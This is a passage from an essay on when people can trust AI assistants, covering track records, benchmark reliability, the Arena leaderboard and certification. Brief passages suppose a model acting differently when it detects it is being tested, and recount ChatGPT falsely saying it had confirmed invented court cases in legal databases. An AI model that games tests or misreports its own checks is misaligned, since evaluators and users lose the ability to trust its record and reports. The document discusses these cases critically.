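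Zheng and colleagues cite research in which aids that encouraged deliberation reduced over-reliance but received worse ratings from users. In their own experiment, clarifying questions made people more satisfied but less careful. A developer who chooses the design users prefer may therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer errors.

### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments followed people using an assistant for their own purposes, so they cannot show whether the aids work in everyday life. Kelley and colleagues note that little research has examined how people check AI output in such settings. Their survey offers some evidence, but only about what people say they do. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and about a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Eleven per cent said they checked when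 a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew.

People may also check more when they know someone is watching. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 64% of the time. Participants in the online experiment opened them 26% of the time. The settings differed in other ways, but someone at home, with no researcher present and no payment for taking part, might open sources even less often.

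The survey respondents who explained why they checked often gave reasons unrelated to the interface. Some had found errors before. One's company required checking every response, another did not want to send a client something wrong, and a third wrote that they were "responsible for the results".

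## Demonstrated performance as a ground for trust

Even people who feel responsible for an AI system's results can't check all of them, so they need some reason to believe the ones they leave unchecked. The most obvious reason is that the system has usually been right before. Most people trust a thermometer for a similar reason, without knowing how it works.

### Believing an opaque system

*Computational reliabilism* is a philosophical version of this idea. Durán and Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán has since extended it to AI. It draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose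 outputs are true most of the time and whose makers built and maintained it in line with certain *reliability indicators*.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three kinds of indicator. *Technical performance* covers the quality of the design, code and data, including tests of how often the system is wrong. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how established theories and findings enter the system, through its design or its training data. The *social construction of scientific beliefs* is the process in which other experts debate, try to replicate, and accept or reject the outputs.

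Their example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and papers for new uses of drugs. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system then advised caution with those patients. According to computational reliabilism, this debate strengthened the justification for the result, although it revealed nothing about how the software worked.

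A drug candidate may have all three kinds of evidence. But when someone asks a chat assistant about a parking fine, no experts debate the reply, so the case for believing it rests mostly on tests of the system's accuracy.

### The demand for transparency

The rival view is that people should believe an output only if they can see how the system arrived at it. This resembles what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, while reliabilism is closer to their extrinsic trust.

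Transparency can help explain why a model made a particular decision, which an accuracy rate cannot do. Durán and Pozzi describe a model that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in that class, so one might suspect that the model had penalized him for his origin. An analysis of the inputs showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most.

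Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to relying on transparency. The first is that the program that explains a model may itself be biased or wrong, so a second program would have to explain the first, and so on. People can end this regress by finding a program simple enough to inspect fully, which is rarely practical, or by accepting one of the explanations without asking for another. The second is that seeing how a system reached an answer does not show that the answer is right. A patient may learn that a model classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, and still not know whether those features justify the diagnosis.

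*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) points out a further difficulty with language models, which often give after-the-fact explanations that do not match how they produced the output.

Reliabilism faces a similar regress, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Someone has to check that the answer key of an accuracy test is correct, and then that the check was sound. Transparency can also expose bad methods without having to justify every output. In a well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. If the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow, the classifier could score very high on an accuracy test.

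### Accurate but unreliable

Durán himself gives an example in which high accuracy is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a model on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their facial features. The model scored 0.954 out of a maximum of 1 for how well it distinguished the two groups. (Durán mistakes this score for the share of faces classified correctly.) When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the model had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference may have nothing to do with a tendency to commit crimes.

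Durán argues that this model would count as unreliable under computational reliabilism despite its score, because the theory's criteria include more than accuracy. That seems right, but the reason for rejecting the model then comes from general knowledge about faces and crime, not from the model's record. Someone who lacks that knowledge and sees only the score has no reason to doubt the model. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge a related problem they call the "tyranny of the few": evaluators seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can count for too much.

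Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a single error with serious consequences can be enough reason to stop regarding a program as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a program that identifies suspects from images of their faces. One false identification among thousands of correct ones barely changes the program's accuracy, but it could help convict an innocent person. In response, Durán proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that an algorithm is reliable.

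A simpler response is to separate how often a system is wrong from how much harm an error does. A court can accept that a program is nearly always right and still require other evidence. This does not cover errors so rare that nobody has seen one yet, and ruling those out takes a very long record of performance.

### How many checks a record needs

Suppose a user checks 50 of an assistant's answers and finds no errors. If the assistant's true error rate is *p*, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

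(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 50 answers, *p* is about 5.8%. The assistant's true error rate may be much lower, or even zero, but an assistant that gets about one answer in 17 wrong would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50 checks.

| Checks without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 checks, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same result. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a user needs 299 checks without an error. If one error turns up, the number rises to about 473.

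At five minutes per check, 300 checks take 25 hours. A user who checks one answer a day needs most of a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Few people will do this even once, let alone for each subject they ask about.

Most users have to depend on other people's checks, which reach them through published tests, audits and other users' reports. Three hundred people who check one answer each produce as much evidence as one person who checks 300, as long as they report correct answers as well as errors and don't check only answers that look suspicious. A user who already knows how similar systems perform may need fewer checks of their own, but that knowledge usually comes from other people's checks too.

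The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but 50 questions on one topic may provide far fewer than 50 independent checks. A model that gives the correct date for one battle in a famous war will probably give correct dates for the others, so the fiftieth correct date adds little evidence that the model is reliable about that war, and hardly any that it is reliable about an obscure one.

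### From the record to the next answer

Even a long record of past answers supports a conclusion about the next one only if the tested answers are a fair sample of the answers the user will get.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán cites, argues that a process's reliability depends on the range of cases used to measure it. The assistant in the earlier example gets 99% of questions about capital cities right and 55% of questions about court decisions. It scores 77% on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 95% if nine-tenths of the questions are about capitals. Both scores are correct, but both overstate how reliable the assistant is for someone asking about a court decision.

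That person should look for a record on court decisions, ideally from the same country and period. But the more closely a category fits the question, the fewer tested answers it contains. If 300 error-free checks are spread evenly over ten subjects, each subject has only 30, and the error rate in any one subject could be as high as 9.5%. Nobody can avoid this trade-off entirely, because every question differs in some way from those already tested.

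Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. A program that identifies faces by the curve of the mouth will probably fail when people wear masks, however well it did before. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because of software reused from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity became too large for the number format the software used to store it.

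The software behind a chat assistant also changes, sometimes without a change of name. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the later version of GPT-4o was much less accurate than the earlier one, so anyone who had carefully measured the earlier version would have been too confident in the later one. Because a new version usually resembles the previous one, the earlier record is still useful after an update, but it should count for less until someone repeats the tests.

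Reusing a published test can inflate scores, because a model's training text may include the questions and answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. It will score 79%, nine points above its accuracy on new questions. Test designers can keep questions secret or write new ones, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

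A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Test questions often have a recognizable form, such as a list of four options or an unusually complete description of a problem. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognize the conditions of an emissions test and reduce emissions only then. A language model could learn similar behaviour without anyone programming it, if its training rewards care in situations that look like tests but not elsewhere. Testing on tasks that look like ordinary use reduces this risk.

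More checks of the same kind would not solve any of these problems. Three thousand correct answers to leaked questions would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.1%, but that limit would apply only to questions the model had already seen.

### Good alone, poor with people

Most tests measure a model by itself, but what matters to users is how well they do with its help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared the two in a study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

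Some participants discussed the scenario with one of three language models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: chose the best action | Conversation with a participant: model mentioned a relevant condition |
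|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants who used them identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model were significantly better than those users at identifying conditions and about equally good at choosing an action.

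Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

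Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

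Part of the gap arises because the models working alone received a complete, well-organized description, whereas in conversation they had to get the details from a person who might not know which ones mattered. Patients at home may not know either, so the complete description is the less realistic test. Real patients would know their own symptoms better than someone reading a scenario, though they might also be frightened.

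The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and its figures are weak evidence of how people would do with current models. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might close much of the gap. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users, and recommend testing systems with real people before release.

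Steinmetz and colleagues build this requirement into a scale that rates how well a system's performance is known rather than how good it is. A system reaches the second of four levels if someone has measured it on at least one similar task. The third level requires systematic measurement on the target task, with an estimate of uncertainty. The fourth also requires measuring how well people do their own task with the system. A medical chatbot with only an exam score, even a high one, would stay at the second level.

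### Telling people how accurate a system is

Once a system's accuracy is known, the simplest way to use it is to tell people the figure. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 Americans and transcripts of a 1950s television game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed the truthful contestant in five transcripts, then saw an AI adviser's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the adviser was right on one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned how many the adviser had got right before deciding whether to switch.

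| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When the advisers' accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three about equally. They expected about 60% accuracy, which was correct only for the best adviser. Showing people the actual accuracy made them rely less on the two weaker advisers but made no clear difference to how much they relied on the best one.

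Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from the worst adviser, because accuracy fell significantly only in the group that did not see the figure. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence that people changed their behaviour. With the worst adviser, the two groups ended up about equally accurate (26% without the figure and 25% with it), because the group that saw it had started lower. With the 40% adviser, people who saw the figure did end up more accurate (44% against 38%).

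Participants also made poor use of the accuracy figure. People who knew that an adviser was right only 20% of the time still switched to its answer in 14% of cases, although a random guess among three contestants is right 33% of the time. Always following the best adviser would have made them right 60% of the time, but they were right only 46% of the time when they saw its accuracy figure and 48% when they didn't. Their own first guesses were right about 37% of the time, but they were about 60% confident in them, so the best adviser seemed no better than they were. People also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy to make good use of a system's accuracy rate.

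This experiment was an unusually easy case because the figure described the same five transcripts that participants were judging, so they did not have to wonder whether the adviser's record applied. A published accuracy rate for a chat assistant comes from questions other than the user's, and possibly from an earlier version of the assistant.

The wording of the figure may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten. On those ten, students who had read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time. The error rate was 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who received no figure.

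Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. Their results support stating the error rate over giving no figure, at least in the second half of the task, when students given no figure had begun to follow the AI more. But the difference in results between the two wordings could easily be due to chance.

In two further experiments, they replaced the figure with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors in one experiment. In the other, it did not reliably reduce them while the AI was giving advice. People who saw the warning in that experiment made errors on 32% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with 35% for people who had the AI's advice but no warning and 4% for people who worked without AI. The task was easy, so the AI's advice caused most of these errors.

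People could not tell which suggestions to reject from the overall error rate alone. In the first experiment, the students who were given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately afterwards (22.3%, when the true rate was 16.7%), but they had followed its wrong advice most often. All ten errors were on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Someone who tested the AI only on the other five mixtures would have seen it get all 50 suggestions right and put its error rate at no more than 5.8%. Measured separately for each mixture, its accuracy would have been 100% for five of them and 0% for the sixth.

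## Reputation as a ground for trust

Few people can test an assistant on the questions they care about, so most go by what others say. They may hear a friend recommend it, read in a newspaper that it invented a court case, or see that a website ranks it third. An assistant's reputation is what people generally believe about it. That belief is useful to a newcomer only if it depends on how good the assistant is.

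### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice with no opinion worth relying on can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a novice's reliance on an expert blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a novice who lacks those reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's. But he distinguishes real experts from *reputational* experts, whom many people believe to be experts, whether or not they are.

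Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) applies the list to a novice choosing between two AI systems and argues that agreement, bias and track record still matter, because they affect how likely any source is to be right.

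Judging experts by how they argue works poorly for AI systems. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of expertise, but warns that coaching can produce them. Every chat assistant replies quickly and smoothly, and can do so on either side of a question.

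Checking for conflicts of interest also works well for AI, though the interests are those of the people involved with the system. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader of an AI review can also ask who paid for it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A layperson today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. But track records can be hard to get. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and a new user of an AI assistant is in much the same position. They can use reputation as a substitute, since it roughly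 summarizes records that other people have seen.

### A thousand endorsements

It seems obvious that more endorsements should mean more trust. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory that this can fail. Suppose a reviewer praises 80% of good assistants and 40% of poor ones, and a reader starts out thinking that a new assistant is equally likely to be either. A favourable review multiplies the odds that it is good by

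P(praise, if the assistant is good) / P(praise, if it is poor)

which is 2. A second favourable review multiplies the odds again, but by a different ratio:

P(second praises, if the first did and the assistant is good) / P(second praises, if the first did and it is poor)

If the second reviewer tested the assistant separately, this ratio is also 2. If the second reviewer just repeated the first, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

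| Favourable reviews | Odds that the assistant is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two, from separate tests | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten, from separate tests | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One, repeated by 999 other people | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A follower who repeats the first review only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the assistant is good or poor. Goldman compares such people to the disciples of a guru, or to people who pass on a rumour. Their agreement counts only if they had some chance of discovering that the first reviewer was wrong, for example by trying the assistant on their own work after reading the review.

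In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions that depend on someone else's are always worthless. One reason to agree is that a person's following can be evidence of their reliability. If many well-informed people choose to rely on one reviewer, that reviewer has probably been right before.

Popularity is weak evidence by this standard. Many people use whichever assistant came with their phone or their employer's software, and would use it even if it were worse. Ten colleagues who recommend an assistant may all have read the same article. Agreement between assistants has the same weakness, because developers train them on much of the same web text, so they can make the same mistakes.

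Independent opinions aren't enough either if people can't tell good answers from bad ones. They are then as likely to praise a poor assistant as a good one, so the likelihood ratio for each person's praise is 1, and the praise provides no evidence that the assistant is good. Adding more people who separately fall for the same fluent style doesn't change this.

### How one leaderboard turns votes into scores

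Public leaderboards try to collect opinions more carefully. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps brands from influencing the vote, and voters don't copy one another.

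A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports rankings. It gives each model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other. On Arena's scale, leaving ties aside,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. Models next to each other on the list can therefore be almost equally good. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. The models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4, so a user would have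 lost little by choosing either one.

Voters choose the answer they prefer without being told which one is correct, so, like the raters in RLHF, they can reward convincing errors. In 2024, LMSYS, the group then running the leaderboard, published an alternative ranking that controlled for an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. This reduces the influence of those features, but it cannot correct a vote for a well-argued falsehood.

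### How developers can influence the ranking

Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model, and each score has a margin of error of 21 points either way. The highest of the 27 will be about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

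LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from noise. The reply is stronger on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena points out that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people vote on the released model.

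New votes remove the luck, but a version that is better at pleasing voters keeps its advantage. LMArena thinks it is good that developers can find that version. It is good only if pleasing voters is the same as serving users, which apparently wasn't the case with Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged entering a version optimized for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did much worse there.

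Developers also learn from the questions and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

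Both sides have something at stake. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies, and says the companies it works with include OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it ranks (LMArena, 2026). That revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Both sides agree that private testing happens, but they disagree about how fair and how harmful it is.

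### What has changed since

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several fixes. In September 2025, the site began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In November it added rankings for eight occupational fields, such as medicine and law, and one for expert-level questions. The expert ranking uses difficult questions but doesn't select expert voters, so the person voting may not be able to recognize the right answer.

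In May 2026, Arena corrected for two biases in votes it had started collecting during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. A ranking introduced in June partly avoids the problem of asking for opinions by also using behaviour, such as whether people download the files an AI agent produces.

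Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena has not adopted this recommendation. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But if a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on the leaderboard, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

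### What reputation is good for

Reputation pools far more experience than any one person can collect. In January 2026, LMArena reported more than 60 million conversations a month. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would probably never affect a particular user, but it would occur about 6,000 times a month across the site.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful. According to Bell, one difference between human advisers and AI systems is that human advisers are vulnerable to the consequences of their judgements. A doctor who gives bad advice may lose patients, whereas a model loses nothing. But the company behind the model can lose its good name, and the more valuable that name is, the more it has to lose. This makes a developer's name better evidence of trustworthiness than mere popularity.

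The incentive depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that skipping a round of testing saves a company $1 million, and a public scandal would cost it $20 million. Running the tests pays if skipping them raises the chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points. If it raises the chance by only 1 point, the expected loss is $200,000, and a company that cares only about its profits will skip the tests.

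Press reports are part of this mechanism. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus recounts how two lawyers were fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. People can learn from such a story that a type of error occurs, but not how common it is, because newspapers don't report the citations that were correct. Magnus also notes that when a chatbot stops giving a publicly denounced answer, its developer may have improved the chatbot in general or only blocked that answer.

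### Where reputation misleads

A reputation usually belongs to a company or a product name, but reliability varies by task and version. Magnus points out that even if we knew how reliable ChatGPT was, we could infer nothing about Gemini's reliability. A user may also trust an assistant on tax law because it has a reputation for writing good code. Rankings by field reduce this problem for people who look them up, but friends who recommend an assistant rarely mention which version they used.

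Reputation also lags behind the system. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and public opinion takes much longer to settle. A new version inherits the last one's reputation, good or bad, while an excellent assistant from an unknown company has none. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic scores to shorten this delay. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the scores come from reward models based on millions of past votes. They are available immediately, but they predict what voters would have preferred, so they can repeat voters' mistakes.

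The most serious limit of reputation as a ground for trust is that only errors people notice can damage it. Suppose one assistant makes four errors per 100 answers and its users notice three of them, while another makes ten and its users notice one. By word of mouth, the second will seem three times as reliable as the first, although it is wrong two and a half times as often. A developer can also improve its reputation by making errors harder to notice, and RLHF may have that effect unintentionally.

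## Certification as a ground for trust

Users can't report errors they don't notice, but a trained assessor can look for them. An assessor can ask an AI assistant questions with known answers, inspect company records that users never see, and issue a certificate if everything meets a standard. Users then don't have to repeat the checks, but they need to know what the assessor checked and how hard it was to pass.

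### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the trade in second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose a good AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to provide, while a poor one is worth 40 and costs 30. If half the systems are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of 70. That doesn't cover the cost of a good system, so the sellers of good systems leave, and the price falls to 40. If 80% of the systems are good, the average value is 88 and the sellers of good systems stay, but they earn only 8 per sale, while sellers of poor systems earn 58.

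Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the AI market has this problem. A company that pays for safety teams and careful testing can't charge more for its product if its rivals make the same claims without spending the money. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a candid company gives critics and competitors a list of its weaknesses, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that disclose little.

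In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small experimental market of this kind. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Without information about the systems, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. They lowered their expectations only partway to match the market, whereas buyers in Akerlof's model would have done so fully.

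Showing people the accuracy of each system helped them avoid the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even people who saw both indicators of quality handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than if they had always relied on those systems. The accuracy figures in the experiment were true, but in a real market a certifier has to make sure of that.

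### The parts of a certificate

A certificate records an assessor's judgement that something met a standard at a certain time. How much trust it supports depends first on the standard, which may require a certain level of accuracy or only that the company measure accuracy. A company that measures an error rate of 30% and files the result could meet the second kind of standard.

The assessor may be the company itself, an outside firm or a public authority. An outside assessor has less reason to overlook faults, but may know less about the system. One assessor may read a company's documents, while another tests the product that customers use. A certificate for a model may not apply to an app built on it, since the app's developer can add instructions and connect the model to other data.

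The company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. According to the economic model in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a certifier with no competitors can earn less if it becomes known for greater accuracy. Strictness attracts sellers of good products but may drive away sellers of poor ones, who also pay fees. Competition can make certifiers more careful if each seller uses only one, but may make them less careful if sellers collect several certificates.

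Finally, a certificate has to expire or be renewed. A fixed period works poorly for AI systems, because a developer may replace the model a week after the assessment.

### How much evidence a certificate provides

A certificate changes the odds that a system is reliable in the same way as a favourable review, so its value depends on how much more often reliable systems are certified than unreliable ones.

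Suppose a buyer starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and every system takes the test:

| Reliable systems that pass | Unreliable systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is reliable | Chance that a failed system is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

With the first test, a certificate raises the probability that a system is reliable only from 50% to 60%. Changing the test to pass every reliable system would raise that to just 62.5%, while changing it instead to fail most of the unreliable ones would raise it to 90%. A buyer deciding how much to trust a certificate should therefore ask how many applicants fail and whether they are the unreliable ones.

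Most certificates are voluntary, so their value also depends on who applies. Suppose every seller of an unreliable system applies, but only 20% of sellers of reliable systems do, perhaps because the others already have good reputations. With the first test, 18% of reliable systems and 60% of unreliable ones get certified. A certified system then has a 23% chance of being reliable, lower than before the buyer saw the certificate. With the strict test, the chance is still 64%.

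Sellers of poor systems can have a stronger reason to apply for certification than sellers of good ones, a pattern economists call *adverse selection*. In the earlier example, once the good systems had left the market, a certificate that raised the price to 100 would be worth 20 per sale to the seller of a good system and 60 to the seller of a poor one. A high fee would therefore deter the good seller first. To keep poor systems out, certification needs a test that they are likely to fail.

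### Seals on websites

Something like this happened with the privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without two of these seals. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for mailing lists and installed downloads to check for junk mail or spyware.

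| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Seeing the seal should therefore have lowered a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy by about 55%. The difference remained when he adjusted for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

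The two companies judged different things. TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data and did not limit how many emails it sent, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, some of the harm came from users assuming the seal covered more than it did.

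TRUSTe relied largely on sites' assessments of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and had not required any changes in response to 3,416 complaints since January 2003. Its membership seems to have worsened. Judged by their later behaviour, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the reputable companies among the early members made the seal attractive to less reputable ones.

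BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members did better. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small. Three of its sites were untrustworthy, while about seven would be expected without any selection. Its checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with his figures. Making a site improve its privacy policy may help its visitors, but it doesn't show that the site is safer than one that never applied.

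Renewal was another weakness. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe responded that it had missed less than 10% of the total checks. Even so, visitors couldn't tell which seals were out of date. TRUSTe changed its name to TrustArc in 2017 and now sells a *Responsible AI Certification*, which it advertises as a way to "boost brand trust".

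Credit-rating agencies also take payment from the companies whose bonds they rate. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. This happened partly because the agencies' statistical models did not predict a nationwide fall in house prices, but payment also contributed, because an agency that gave lower ratings risked losing the business to a competitor.

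### Processes, test results and outcomes

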